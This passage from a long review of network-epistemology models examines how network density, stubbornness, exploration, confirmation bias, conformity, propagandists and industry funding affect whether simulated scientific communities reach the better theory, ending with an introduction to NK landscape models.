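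The margin matters so much because it is a hundred times the initial difference between the theories, and without criticism the true difference takes more than 10,000 rounds to grow that large. In the meantime, most scientists stay with the theory they started on, so both theories get tested. Communities with the margin never agreed on the worse theory. When scientists' hesitation already keeps both theories under test, a sparse network adds little benefit and still slows the community down.

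These findings go further than those of Rosenstock and colleagues, because the cycle can lose its advantage even on a hard problem. But they depend on some generous assumptions. In the model, criticism always pushes a theory towards its true worth, whereas real critics sometimes talk people out of good ideas. The model also assumes that the field eventually returns to the better theory, which isn't guaranteed if the inferior theory keeps working passably well.

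The result also depends on the measure. Frey and Šešelja recorded how long communities spent with everyone working on the worse theory, in runs without the margin where both theories had supporters at the start. This period was shorter on average in the cycle than in the complete network for three of the four combinations of criticism and reluctance. In the fourth, which had both, it was very short in both networks and slightly shorter in the complete one. A sparse network of reluctant scientists can therefore still be better at avoiding a long shared mistake. It presumably loses its overall advantage because the better theory takes longer to reach everyone.

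### Other shapes and larger networks

Cycles and complete networks are extreme cases. Zollman (2025) observes that real social networks differ in how dense they are, how unequally links are distributed and how often a person's friends know one another. Two networks with the same density can therefore work differently.

*Ignorance in Social Networks* (2023) compares four network shapes, each with 64 researchers and about 3% of the possible links. In a star, everyone shares results only with one central person. A Barabási–Albert network grows one person at a time, and newcomers tend to link to people who already have many links, so a few members become hubs. A Watts–Strogatz network starts as a ring, and the modeller then redirects some links at random. The new option had a success rate of 0.501, and each researcher ran 64 trials per round. The averages below cover only runs that ended in agreement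 on the better option. The complete network of 64 is included for comparison.

| Network of 64 researchers | Average rounds to correct agreement |
|---|---|
| Complete | 419 |
| Star | 68,818 |
| Cycle | 109,127 |
| Barabási–Albert | 119,976 |
| Watts–Strogatz | 120,596 |

Low density accounts for most of the delay. Even the star, the fastest of the sparse networks, takes about 160 times as long as the complete network. Shape also matters, since the star takes little more than half as long as the two slowest networks. The difference between those two is too small to mean much, and it was not statistically significant with 16 trials per round.

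The Watts–Strogatz network was slower than the ring, even though random links usually bring the members of a network closer together. With only two links per person, each shortcut requires breaking the ring somewhere else. That probably leaves some researchers at the end of long chains, where results arrive late.

In Barabási–Albert and Watts–Strogatz networks with about half of all possible links, communities also took longer to agree when some members had many more links than others. But this inequality explained only about 6% of the variation in that time, and it made no detectable difference in the sparsest of these networks. The star is the most unequal shape and was the fastest of the four sparse ones, so inequality in itself can't cause the delay.

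Zollman had found no relation between this kind of inequality and success among networks of six researchers. The two findings are compatible, because he measured how often communities were right, while *Ignorance in Social Networks* measures how long the successful ones took. The comparison of shapes therefore doesn't show whether the faster star is also less reliable, as the wheel was in Zollman's simulations.

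## Ways to keep disagreement alive long enough, and what they cost

Cutting links between scientists helps a community only because it makes someone more likely to keep testing the neglected theory. Stubborn or curious scientists would have the same effect, as would a funder who pays for unpopular work. Modellers have tried all of these, along with bias and distrust, and most help on hard problems. Some also leave the community permanently divided.

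### Strong opinions

The researchers in Zollman's 2010 model began with weak opinions because he drew their numbers of imaginary successes and failures from between 0 and 4. He then raised the maximum, which made the researchers more confident on average but no better informed. He compared groups of seven researchers connected in a cycle, a wheel and a complete network.

Up to a maximum of 1,000, little changed and the cycle still did best. Around 3,000, the three networks were almost equally reliable, though slightly less so than the best network at either extreme. Beyond that the order reversed, and the complete network did best by a wide margin, since its reliability had risen while the cycle's had fallen.

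An example shows why strong opinions hurt the cycle. Suppose a researcher starts with 2,100 imaginary successes and 4,900 imaginary failures for the better option, so she expects it to succeed 30% of the time. Its true rate is 0.5. After she has seen *n* real trials with average luck, her estimate is

0.5 − 1,400/(7,000 + *n*).

If she already knows that the other option succeeds at a rate of 0.499, she will switch only when *n* reaches about 1.39 million, or 1,393 batches. With an equally pessimistic opinion worth only four trials, she would have switched after less than one batch. Seeing 1,393 batches takes her 232 rounds in a complete network where her six colleagues all use the better option, and 1,393 rounds in a cycle where only one neighbour uses it. In the cycle, she starts producing results for the neighbour on her other side only after she switches, and that neighbour may be just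 as sceptical.

Most of the cycle's extra failures at high maximums were communities that still disagreed when Zollman stopped the runs after 10,000 rounds. He thought it fair to count these runs as failures because 10,000 rounds is a very long time. A later cut-off would presumably have improved the cycle's score, but a community that takes so long to agree is not an attractive model for science.

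Stubbornness can therefore replace sparse links, but combining the two makes things worse. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a review of research on networks and group performance, describes a similar pattern in other models. Groups do best when the network favours exploration and the members' way of learning favours exploitation, or the reverse, and worst when both favour the same one.

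### Deliberate exploration

Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016), in *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature*, dropped the assumption of myopic choice. The scientists in their model usually pursue the theory that looks best, but with a small probability *q* they try another. Computer scientists call this an ε-greedy rule, but this report already uses ε for a difference in success rates. Moderate exploration made the simulated communities more likely to agree on the better theory.

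The log-odds formula given earlier shows how exploration helps a community recover, and why recovery is faster in dense networks. Suppose that ten researchers in the 2007 model have all become too pessimistic about the new option, with credences of 0.3. Their log-odds must rise by 0.847 before they return to it, which takes about 106 batches of 1,000 trials, since each batch adds 0.008 on average. If *q* is 0.1, the ten together produce about one batch per round, so a complete network recovers after about 106 rounds. A member of a cycle sees the work of only three people and needs about 350 rounds to see as much evidence. As long as researchers keep exploring, bad luck cannot end the research permanently, and missing links mostly just delay the recovery.

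It is hard to get anyone to explore. Suppose that running a trial of the less promising theory lowers a scientist's expected success by four units, and that each of the ten people who see the result, including her, gains one unit. The community gains six units overall, but she loses three. She would rather let a colleague run the trial and read the results, and the colleague would rather leave it to her, which economists call free riding. Free riding is most tempting in a dense network, where everyone can expect to see whatever the others find. Zollman had already given it as one reason for making his simulated scientists myopic, since selfish people who leave exploration to each other behave much as myopic ones do.

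Kummerfeld and Zollman used their model to challenge the common view that science does best when scientists are left to themselves. They concluded that encouraging unpopular, risky work would help in some situations. Rosenstock and colleagues found that this model's results, like those of the 2007 model, depend on the parameter values.

If scientists explore at a constant rate, a fraction *q* of their work keeps going to the worse option even after everyone knows it is worse. With *q* at 0.1 and success rates that differ by 0.001, the community loses one success in every 10,000 trials. If the rates differ by 0.2, it loses 200 in the same number of trials. Exploration therefore loses few successes on hard problems, where it is most useful, and many on easy ones, where the community would probably have found the answer anyway. Scientists can avoid most of this loss by exploring less as evidence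 accumulates, provided that the rate of exploration doesn't fall too fast.

### Rejecting unwelcome results

People also stick with a theory because they discount evidence against it. Gabriel and O'Connor (2022), in *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?*, added this habit to the 2010 model. When a researcher hears of a colleague's result, she works out how probable it was given her current beliefs. If that probability is λ, she accepts the result with probability

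λ^*t*,

where *t* measures her intolerance. At *t* = 0 she accepts everything. At *t* = 0.5 she accepts a result with a λ of 0.05 about 22% of the time, and at *t* = 1 only 5% of the time. She always accepts her own results.

Gabriel and O'Connor found that the more intolerant the researchers were, the more often the community agreed on the better option. This held in small wheel networks, with 1,000 runs per setting, and in larger random networks where each pair of researchers had a 50% chance of a link. Biased researchers stay with their theories longer, so the community tests both options for longer. As with the other methods, agreement took more time, sometimes far more, and the bias made little difference when the problem was easy.

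Part of the improvement may have little to do with bias. Any exact number of successes in a batch of 1,000 trials is improbable. Even a researcher who is certain that the success rate is 0.5 assigns a probability of only about 0.025 to the most likely count, 500. At *t* = 1 she would therefore ignore more than 97% of her colleagues' results, including those that fit her beliefs perfectly, which is much like cutting most of her links. But Gabriel and O'Connor also tried a cruder rule, under which researchers consider only which option a batch supports and how likely they think that option is to be better. More intolerance again produced more correct agreement, so the result doesn't depend on the tiny probabilities of exact counts.

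Biased researchers help the community succeed, but they make poorer choices in the meantime, even if they are more likely to be right in the end. They ignore free evidence, and the statistician I. J. Good proved that someone who wants the best expected outcome never does worse by taking account of it. Gabriel and O'Connor don't recommend the bias to scientists, but they think it may help groups that have no better way to coordinate exploration.

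### Listening to some colleagues more than others

Distrust between groups can have a similar effect. In Fazelpour and Rubin's *Diversity and homophily in group inquiry*, researchers belong to one of two social groups and may give less weight to results from the other. At a trust level of one half, for example, 510 successes in 1,000 trials by a researcher in the other group count as 255 in 500, which is the same success rate but changes the listener's beliefs less.

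In an earlier model, Fazelpour and Daniel Steel had found that a small amount of mutual distrust makes agreement on the better option more likely. Fazelpour and Rubin added homophily, the tendency of researchers to link with similar people. In this setting, homophilic networks generally did better than random ones, presumably because misleading results spread more slowly from one group to the other. But when researchers both linked mainly to their own group and trusted it more, the two groups could become polarized and never agree on the truth.

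People who keep disagreement alive do not always benefit from it. In a dissertation chapter, *Epistemic Advantage on the Margin*, Wu (2023) modelled a dominant group that ignores results from a marginalized group, while the marginalized group learns from everyone. Because the dominant group has less evidence, its members disagree and test both options for longer. The marginalized group learns from all these tests, so it is more likely to find the better option than it would be in a community without the bias, while the dominant group is less likely to. Being right more often is still poor compensation for the marginalized group, whose discoveries are ignored and may earn it no credit.

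### When disagreement becomes permanent

All of these methods slow agreement, and stronger versions of some of them prevent it. In a 2018 model by Cailin O'Connor and James Weatherall, scientists give less weight to results from colleagues whose beliefs differ from their own. According to Gabriel and O'Connor's summary, a little of this distrust does no harm, but more of it splits the community into camps.

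A split can become permanent if scientists ignore anyone whose credence differs from theirs by more than 0.5. Suppose one scientist has a credence of 0.7 in a new treatment that really is better, and another has a credence of 0.1. The first keeps testing the treatment and becomes more confident as trials succeed. The second doesn't use it and ignores the first scientist's results, so her credence stays at 0.1 and the gap between them grows. A third scientist whose credence is close enough to both could connect them, but if she is persuaded too, the second scientist soon stops listening to her as well.

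Gabriel and O'Connor found the same danger in a stronger form of confirmation bias. The researchers in their model discarded any result that was less probable, given their current beliefs, than a fixed cut-off. As the cut-off rose, more communities split, and fewer reached agreement, whether correct or incorrect. Low cut-offs sometimes slightly increased the number of individuals with true beliefs, but high ones clearly reduced it.

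In the models of O'Connor and Weatherall, Wu, and Gabriel and O'Connor, polarization appears only when some researchers ignore certain results completely. If every result has at least a small chance of being accepted, the researchers keep influencing one another and eventually agree. This distinction is clear in a simulation that can run as long as necessary, but it is less useful to a real community, which sees only that its members still disagree. Gabriel and O'Connor point out that if they had stopped their simulations early, the results under moderate and strong bias would have looked much more alike.

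### Higher standards and assigned work

Scientists could instead share everything, believe what the evidence supports, and require more evidence before they drop a theory, as Rosenstock and colleagues suggested. In the 2007 model, for example, everyone could agree to keep testing the new option until their credence fell below 0.2, rather than 0.5.

At a credence of 0.5, the odds against the new option are even, and at 0.2 they are 4 to 1. If the option really is better, the chance that the credence of the most optimistic researcher in a complete network ever falls to 0.2 is therefore at most a quarter of her starting odds against it. For ten researchers with starting credences spread evenly between 0 and 1, the community's average chance of failure falls from one ninth to one thirty-sixth, or 2.8%. This is about the same as in a cycle of ten, but here every researcher is still linked to every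 other.

Keeping disagreement alive does harm when the new option is worse. The last person testing it must see enough bad results to lower her log-odds by a further 1.386, which takes about 173 extra batches on average. If each trial is a patient, about 173,000 more people receive the worse treatment, and about 173 of them miss a recovery they would otherwise have had. By comparison, premature consensus on the worse treatment prevents one recovery in every thousand patients for as long as it lasts.

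Doctors might not be allowed to follow such a rule. In medical ethics, the principle of equipoise permits a doctor to enrol patients in a trial only if she is uncertain which treatment is better for them. A doctor who thinks a treatment has only a 20% chance of being better may not be uncertain enough. While the profession is divided, doctors can each test the treatment they believe in. Once almost all of them prefer the old treatment, continuing to test the new one may be unethical, however useful the results would be.

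A community can also assign people to work on neglected theories, which doesn't require anyone to believe those theories or ignore a colleague's results. In a review that Gabriel and O'Connor summarize, Wu and O'Connor argue that science has better ways to preserve diversity than stubbornness, and that centralized funding bodies can promote the right amount of exploration. A funder might reserve a tenth of its money for alternatives to the leading theory. If one researcher in ten works full time on a neglected theory, the others see as much new evidence as if all ten had spent a tenth of their time on it.

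Permanent specialists also suit laboratories that cannot easily change direction. A brain-imaging group with expensive equipment may need years to switch methods, while a group that builds computer models might switch in weeks. But specialists on a neglected theory will probably make fewer discoveries than their colleagues and earn less credit, so a fair funder would compensate them with longer grants or better pay.

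The funder must also choose which neglected theories to fund. If it relies on reviewers from a field that has settled too early, they will share the field's mistake. A lottery among proposals that pass a basic check would reduce the reviewers' influence, and a weighted lottery could still favour the more promising proposals. Several independent funders would be safer than one, because a single funder's misjudgement affects everybody at once. Bala and Goyal's farmers were better off without a Royal Family for much the same reason.

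### What the same protection costs

The table uses the 2007 model to compare several of these methods on the same problem. It starts from a complete network of ten researchers, with 1,000 trials per round and a new option that succeeds at a rate of 0.501. The first two rows come from simulations, and the rest come from the calculations above and in earlier sections.

| Change to the complete network of ten | Chance of permanently choosing the worse option | Main cost |
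|---|---|---|
| None | about 11% | |
| Remove 35 of the 45 links, leaving a cycle | about 3% | Good results spread slowly |
| Add 27 researchers and link everyone | about 3% | Nearly four times as many people |
| Test the new option until credence falls below 0.2 | under 3% | About 173 extra batches when the new option is worse |
| Everyone explores a tenth of the time | none | A tenth of the work goes to the worse option for ever |

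Cutting links looks unattractive in the table because a higher standard gives the same protection and lets everyone see all the evidence. But the results rest on the assumptions that researchers will follow the rules even when they would rather work on the leading theory, and that their starting credences are evenly spread. The even spread accounts for much of the protection in the third and fourth rows.

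In *Group problem solving*, Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2024) show how much the best network density depends on community size and the time available. In their simulations, the two options had success rates of 0.5 and 0.49, researchers were uncertain about both, and each researcher ran only one trial per round. They ran each setting 1,000 times and measured the share of researchers who preferred the better option at the end.

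| Rounds allowed | Community sizes for which sparser was better throughout | Best density for larger communities |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | up to 8 | about 35% |
| 10,000 | up to 12 | about 20% |

A large, very sparse community preserves plenty of disagreement but has too little time to spread the right answer. More time makes lower densities worthwhile but requires many more trials. A community of 48 researchers runs 96,000 trials in 2,000 rounds and 480,000 in 10,000 rounds.

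Networks with similar average scores can also differ in risk. With 48 researchers and 2,000 rounds, networks with densities of about 4% and 78% both ended with an average of about 80% of researchers on the better option. In the sparse network, most runs ended close to that average. In the dense network, the whole community chose the better option in about three-quarters of runs and the worse one in the rest. A funder who most wants to avoid losing the better theory should prefer the sparse network, while one who needs everyone to act on the same answer might accept the dense network's risk that everyone will be wrong.

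A failure rate of 25% is far above the 0.88% that Rosenstock and colleagues found for a complete network of 100. The starting beliefs probably explain the difference, since a large group in the 2007 model is likely to include someone who is almost certain of the better option. Jonard and colleagues gave everyone weak opinions about both options, so in a dense network the pooled results soon give everybody nearly the same estimates. If so, adding researchers protects against failure much less than the first table might suggest.

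A community can combine disagreement with fast communication by dividing into close-knit groups that are loosely connected. Jonard and colleagues tested this with 96 researchers. They began with dense groups joined by very few links, then redirected some links at random, keeping the network's density constant. The first few redirected links improved the results sharply, and groups of 12, 16 or 24 did best when about 10% of the links had been redirected. Each group could settle quickly on an answer and still learn through its links to other groups if they had found a better one.

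Groups can also work separately for a limited time. The four teams that produced images of a black hole for the Event Horizon Telescope project worked apart, using different methods, before they compared their images. This protected them from copying one another's errors. The benefit differed slightly from the one in Zollman's models, since all four teams were working on the same question and none was pursuing a neglected theory.

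Jonard and colleagues (2025) compared five ways to avoid premature consensus: less dense networks, larger communities, stronger prior beliefs, adaptive learning methods, and weak ties. They found that greater accuracy often requires far more resources. Comparing communities only by how often they reach the correct answer will therefore tend to favour whichever does the most research.

Weak ties also help if the best option changes over time. *Learning, Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Pattathil, 2023) models people who learn quickly through strong ties and slowly through weak ones. When the environment changed fast enough, any network with only strong ties did little better in the long run than random choice, because everyone moved to the current best option and was slow to notice when it stopped being best. Networks with both kinds of tie could do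 much better. A community in this situation needs some diversity permanently, because there is no final answer to agree on.

### A general principle

Smaldino, Moser and colleagues (2024) argue in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* that many of these methods work by extending transient diversity. Some make a group consider a wider range of solutions, and others slow the spread of information. They draw on models of organizations, evolution and invention as well as network epistemology. They compare the idea to a discovery in evolutionary biology that several apparently separate explanations of altruism all relied on altruists meeting each other more often than they would by chance.

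Smaldino and colleagues claim that many, perhaps most, known ways of improving group solutions extend transient diversity, and the models in this section support that well. Smaldino and colleagues also make a bolder claim, that any mechanism that extends transient diversity will improve the solution on which the group eventually agrees. Wu's model fits this claim poorly, because the dominant group keeps its diversity for longer and still becomes less likely to find the truth.

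Smaldino and colleagues allow for several exceptions. Simple problems don't need the extra diversity, and people with conflicting interests may not cooperate well enough to use it. Combining methods of preserving diversity also may not combine their benefits, as Zollman found when he modeled stubborn researchers in sparse networks. Smaldino and colleagues also cite several studies in which well-connected networks did better when something else preserved diversity.

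The bold claim is also limited to the quality of the solution a group finally reaches. It doesn't account for what is lost by waiting, and it doesn't apply to groups that never agree. A research funder can't use it to judge whether a disagreement has already lasted long enough. A later section considers whether diversity causes the improvement or merely tends to accompany it.

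## Imitation, conformity and interested parties

In the models described so far, communities settled on the wrong answer because honest trials gave misleading results and researchers then stopped testing. This can also happen when good evidence is available, because researchers copy one another's conclusions, want to fit in, or listen to someone with a stake in the outcome. Sparse networks reduce some of these dangers and make others worse.

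### Announcing a conclusion without the evidence

In Zollman's version of the marble game mentioned earlier, each player privately draws three marbles from the bag before announcing a colour. She hears every earlier announcement but never sees anyone else's marbles. Suppose two-thirds of the marbles are one colour, that colour is equally likely to be red or blue, and players put back each marble before drawing the next. Each red marble then doubles a player's odds that the bag is mostly red, and each blue one halves them.

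The first player names the colour she drew more often. If she says "red", everyone else's odds that the bag is mostly red rise to 20/7, or about 2.9, because she would say so with probability 20/27 if the bag is mostly red and 7/27 if it is mostly blue. Suppose the second player then draws two blue marbles and one red. Her odds halve to about 1.4, so she still says "red". She would say "blue" only if she drew three blue marbles. The next player therefore learns only that she did not draw three blues, and his odds are multiplied by just 26/19, or about 1.4.

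| Player, if everyone before her said "red" | Odds on red before she draws | Draws that would make her say "blue" |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | Two or three blue |
| Second | 2.9 | Three blue |
| Third | 3.9 | Three blue |
| Fourth | 5.4 | Three blue |
| Fifth | 7.3 | Three blue |
| Sixth | 10.0 | None |

Three blue marbles divide the odds by eight, which is no longer enough to change the sixth player's mind. She says "red" whatever she draws, so her announcement carries no information, and neither do any that follow. If the bag is mostly blue, the first five players all say "red" about 6% of the time, and everyone after them repeats the mistake. The hundredth player knows no more than the sixth did, even though a hundred players would have drawn 300 marbles between them, easily enough to settle the question.

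Economists call this an information cascade. Each player improves her own chance of being right by following the others, but later players then can't tell what she drew. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2024) note in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* that a cascade can stop learning completely and that the resulting mass behaviour is fragile. In the marble game, the odds stay at ten to one however many people follow. If someone drew four blue marbles in public, the odds would fall below even, and the next player would go by her own draw again. A cascade also can't last forever if players sometimes get private evidence strong enough to outweigh any number of announcements.

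Zollman reviews laboratory versions of the game, in which groups waste much of their information. But some subjects trust their own draw over the crowd, which helps the people after them.

Showing one another the marbles would prevent the cascade. It would not help the researchers in Zollman's bandit models, who already share their results and need someone to start testing the abandoned theory again. (A later section considers how far people in AI safety defer to one another's conclusions.)

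### Scientists who want to fit in

The marble players care only about being right. Weatherall and O'Connor (2023), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, modelled researchers who also gain from doing what their neighbours do. The researchers share results and update their beliefs as in Zollman's 2010 model. If *a* of a researcher's neighbours used option A in the last round and *b* used option B, she values A at

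*k*(*a* − *b*) + her estimate of A's success rate,

where *k* is the strength of her wish to conform. She values B in the same way, with *a* and *b* swapped. She therefore chooses B only if she thinks its success rate is higher than A's by more than 2*k*(*a* − *b*).

If nine neighbours all use A, she needs an advantage of 18*k* before she will switch. At *k* = 0.0005 this is only 0.009, which good evidence can provide. At *k* = 0.1 it is 1.8, so no evidence would make her switch, because success rates differ by at most 1.

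Weatherall and O'Connor simulated ten researchers in randomly linked networks. The researchers chose between two options, with success rates of 0.5 and 0.55, and ran five trials per round. Everyone ended up using the better option in 96% of runs at *k* = 0.0005, but in only 55% at *k* = 0.1, little better than chance. Strong conformists also chose almost at random when there were more options. At *k* = 0.5, communities found the best of three options in 34% of runs, the best of four in 25% and the best of five in 19%. Without conformity, they found the best of five in more than 88% of runs.

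Conformity can also hide disagreement. At *k* = 0.1, all ten researchers acted alike in 99% of runs, but their beliefs agreed in only about 16%. Weatherall and O'Connor give the example of Charles Maitland, an eighteenth-century physician who knew that deliberately infecting people with a little smallpox could protect them. He had seen it work in Turkey but was reluctant to do it in front of his English colleagues. Confirmation bias and distrust, discussed in the previous section, make people ignore evidence, whereas conformity made Maitland hesitate to produce more of it where other doctors could see.

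Network shape matters much more when conformity is strong. At *k* = 0.1, a cycle of ten researchers reached the better option in 87% of runs, and a wheel did so in 57%. In a cycle, a researcher on the border between two camps has one neighbour in each, so the social pressures cancel out and she follows the evidence. In a wheel, everyone puts pressure on the researcher at the hub, who also influences everyone else.

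Weatherall and O'Connor also modeled two tightly knit groups joined by a single link. With strong enough conformity, the groups settled on different options in 25% to 50% of runs. The member of the mistaken group who had the outside link could see that the other option was better, but she kept doing what her own group did, so the group never saw her try it.

Links in this model carry both evidence and social pressure, so the cycle's good score isn't clear support for cutting links. Real scientists might read everyone's results while caring about the approval of only a few colleagues. Weatherall and O'Connor suggest studying that case separately.

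Conformity can also help. In another of Zollman's models, people begin with independent private information, gather no more, and adopt whichever opinion most of their neighbours hold. This often makes them more accurate, because copying is their only way to pool what they know. In Weatherall and O'Connor's model, researchers can share the data directly, which removes most of this benefit. They found one exception, a complete network in which researchers occasionally ignored social pressure and acted on their beliefs. Strong conformity could improve the results there because it made minority opinions last longer.

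### Copying whatever seems to work

A scientist might instead copy the colleagues whose theories seem most successful, which sounds more sensible than copying the majority. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, 2026) tested this policy in 2,301 simulations, each with 20 to 200 scientists. The scientists studied an artificial world with three to eight variables, where patches of regular structure lay among random noise. Each scientist ran experiments, and her theory was a small neural network fitted to the results.

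In each round, some scientists copied parts of a colleague's network. Louis and Dubova varied how strongly this depended on apparent success, meaning how well a theory fitted the data already collected. The probability that a scientist would be chosen to copy someone was proportional to

e^(error/*T*),

where the error is her theory's misfit to those data. If *T* is small, the scientists with the worst-fitting theories do nearly all the copying, and they copy from the best-fitting ones. If *T* is large, copying is close to random. Louis and Dubova also measured actual success, by testing each theory on new data from the part of the world that it was meant to explain.

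Even when scientists didn't copy each other, their theories did worse on the new data than their apparent success suggested. This was partly due to overfitting, where a theory with many adjustable parts fits the noise in its data. The gap grew as the world became more complex. When scientists copied theories that seemed successful, they spread the overfitted ones.

A stronger preference for success had almost no effect on the average actual quality of theories. The correlation was −0.05, which accounts for less than 0.3% of the variation between runs. But it improved the worst quarter of theories (a correlation of 0.36) and made the best quarter worse (−0.57). Scientists working on the same part of the world also made more similar predictions. The median distance between their predictions was 5.5 when the preference was strong and 20.7 when it was weak.

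Recognizing good theories did not solve the problem. Louis and Dubova examined communities that strongly favoured success and in which the most-copied scientists tended to have the best theories. The best quarter of theories in these communities still had a median error of 88, compared with 68 in communities that ignored success. The communities that favoured success could spread the best theory they had, but they explored too little to find a better one.

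Whether this trade-off is harmful depends on the field. Raising the quality of the worst theories is valuable if people act on every theory, as when each hospital follows its own treatment plan. A field that eventually keeps only its best theory loses more, provided its researchers can tell which theory is best.

Louis and Dubova also used a computer to search for the settings that maximized apparent success. The search favoured strong success-based copying and the most complex theories allowed. Compared with random settings, the chosen ones ranked at the 81st percentile for apparent success and the 32nd for actual success. Copying doesn't fully explain this gap, since complex theories are also easier to overfit. All the scientists in a given run followed the same policy, so a mixture of copiers and independent thinkers might do better.

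Under the chosen settings, influence was about as unequal as citations are in five real sciences. This is weak evidence that real scientists copy this way, because citations can be unequal for many other reasons, including the advantage older papers have.

### A member who always reports for one side

Everyone in these models reports honestly. *The Problem of Intransigently Biased Agents* (Holman and Bruner, 2015) added an agent whose results always lean towards the worse theory, and this prevented the community from ever converging on the truth. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) point out in *How to Beat Science and Influence People* that the honest scientists did best when they were highly connected to one another, and they take this as a limit on Zollman's case for sparse networks.

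More links can help by diluting the biased member's results, as simple averages show. Suppose a new treatment works 50% of the time, the old one works 48% of the time, and the biased member's trials of the new one succeed only 40% of the time. If everyone tests the new treatment, each of her neighbours in a ring sees two honest batches of results for every biased one. Their estimates settle at about 46.7%, so they prefer the old treatment. In a complete network of ten, everyone sees nine honest batches for every biased one. The estimates settle at 49%, which is still too low but above 48%, so everyone chooses the new treatment.

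A more extreme bias can reverse the advantage. If the biased member reports a success rate of 20%, the average in the complete network falls to 47% and everyone chooses the old treatment. In a ring, only her two neighbours would see her results. Dense links therefore help when honest results can outweigh the biased ones, but otherwise they spread the error to more people.

Scientists can do better by cutting only the biased member's links. One remedy that Holman and Bruner explored lets agents choose whom to trust. Large studies make it easier to tell whom to trust, because a 40% success rate is more than six standard deviations below 50% in a batch of 1,000 trials but unremarkable in a batch of ten. A scientist with many links also has more honest results to compare with the suspicious ones.

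### Misleading people with real results

Someone can mislead the public using only genuine results. In 1954, the American tobacco industry sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that emphasized research favourable to smoking. It also paid for studies and published those that suited it. Weatherall and colleagues modelled both tactics by adding two kinds of agent to Zollman's 2007 model. Policy makers run no trials, hear from some of the scientists and start out sceptical of the better option. A propagandist sends them every genuine result that makes the better option look worse. In many runs the scientists reached the truth while the policy makers became nearly certain of the opposite.

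The log-odds formula shows how this happens. Suppose that the better option succeeds 55% of the time and every scientist tests it ten times per round. An average study then has one more success than failures. About 26% of studies have more failures than successes, and the propagandist passes these on. Averaged over all the scientists, this adds about 0.79 surplus failures per scientist per round. A policy maker who listens to *k* of the *K* scientists therefore moves towards the truth, on average, only if

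*k* > 0.79*K*.

She would have to follow about 80% of the scientists in the field, or 44% if she noticed when the propagandist repeated a result she had already heard and counted it only once. If every study had 100 trials, she could follow as few as 8%, even without spotting the repeats. Hiring more scientists makes matters worse if she still listens to the same number, because the propagandist then has more misleading studies to choose from.

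A propagandist who runs her own studies should make them as small as possible. With 1,000 patients, she could run 1,000 one-patient studies and publish only the 450 or so failures. A single study of all 1,000 patients would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of favouring the wrong side. Weatherall and colleagues also modelled a well-meaning journalist who always reports one result for each side. This reporting slowed the policy makers' progress towards the truth but did not reverse it.

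These results show that prolonged disagreement can do harm, because when the propagandist is winning, every extra round of debate takes policy makers further from the truth. With a success rate of 55% and five trials per study, policy makers did better when the scientists formed a complete network, where they agreed sooner. With a success rate of 70% and 20 trials, policy makers did better with the slower cycle, which gave them longer to learn. However, the simulations stopped once the scientists agreed. A real propagandist could keep circulating old studies, so quick agreement probably protects the public less than it does in the model.

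### Funding the researchers who already agree

A company can also influence scientists without asking any of them to change their views. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) gives the example of drugs for irregular heartbeats. Some researchers judged the drugs by whether they suppressed the irregular beats, which took days or weeks to measure. Others wanted to count deaths, which took years. Drug companies funded the first group, whose members published prolifically, gained influence and made their method standard. A large trial later showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, they had killed tens or even hundreds of thousands of people.

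In Holman and Bruner's simulations, 20 researchers measure success in different ways, and some of their methods make the drug look better than it is. Newcomers learn their methods from established researchers, and are more likely to learn from those who run more trials. The company pays for extra trials by researchers whose methods make the drug look good enough. If everyone runs 75 trials per round and the company pays four of the 20 to run another 100 each, the chance that a newcomer learns from one of those four rises from 20% to 37%.

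Company funding made the community less likely to choose the better option, even though every researcher was honest and no one changed their views because of the money. The results were similar in dense and sparse networks, so rearranging the links would not have solved the problem. The company needed researchers with different methods to choose from, because it had nobody to favour if everyone measured success in the same way.

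Independent funding can make the bias worse. A public agency that funds the most productive researchers will also reward those the company favours, because the company has already made them more productive. Holman and Bruner conclude that such funding needs further restrictions, and they consider an agency that ignores work done for industry when it compares researchers' output.

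## Searching among many possible approaches

In the earlier models, researchers mostly chose between two theories, and work on one revealed nothing about the other. A real research programme involves many smaller choices of method and assumption, and two approaches that share most of these choices will often do about equally well. Landscape models allow for this by treating each possible approach as a point in a space, with similar approaches close together. The height of the ground at each point is the quality of that approach, and the researchers try to reach higher ground.

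### A landscape with eight approaches

Suppose that each team developing a drug must choose between an old and a new method at three steps: picking compounds by hand or by computer, testing them on mice or on human tissue, and finding the dose by trial and error or by calculation. The new methods work well together, the old ones work fairly well together, and mixtures tend to do badly.

For example, suppose the first two decisions depend on each other and the third depends on the second. The quality of an approach is the average of the three decisions' contributions. A decision contributes 0.9 if it and the decision it depends on are both "yes", 0.6 if both are "no", and 0.3 if they differ.

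| Computer screening | Human tissue | Calculated dose | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0.60 |
| No | No | Yes | 0.50 |
| No | Yes | No | 0.30 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.50 |
| Yes | No | No | 0.40 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.30 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0.70 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.90 |

A team can improve by changing one decision at a time and keeping any change that raises the quality. Team A uses only the old methods and scores 0.60. Changing any one decision would lower its score, so it stays on this local peak. Team B tests on human tissue and calculates the dose but still picks compounds by hand, and it scores 0.50. Left alone, it will eventually try computer screening and reach 0.90.

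If team B sees team A's results first, it will copy team A, because 0.60 is better than 0.50. Both teams are then stuck at 0.60. If team B had tried computer screening before seeing those results, team A would have copied team B and both would have reached 0.90. Both teams knew exactly how good their approaches were, so unlucky data did not cause the mistake.

### What makes a landscape rugged

Many landscape models use the NK model, which biologists devised to study how genes affect one another's contributions to fitness. For a list *d* of *N* yes-or-no decisions, the quality is

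*Q*(*d*) = (1/*N*) · Σ *c*ᵢ(*d*ᵢ; *S*ᵢ),

where the sum runs over all *N* decisions. *S*ᵢ stands for the *K* other decisions that affect decision *i*, and *c*ᵢ is the contribution of decision *i*, a number between 0 and 1. The computer draws a separate random contribution for every combination of *d*ᵢ and *S*ᵢ. The drug example has *N* = 3 and *K* = 1, with tidier contributions than a computer would draw.

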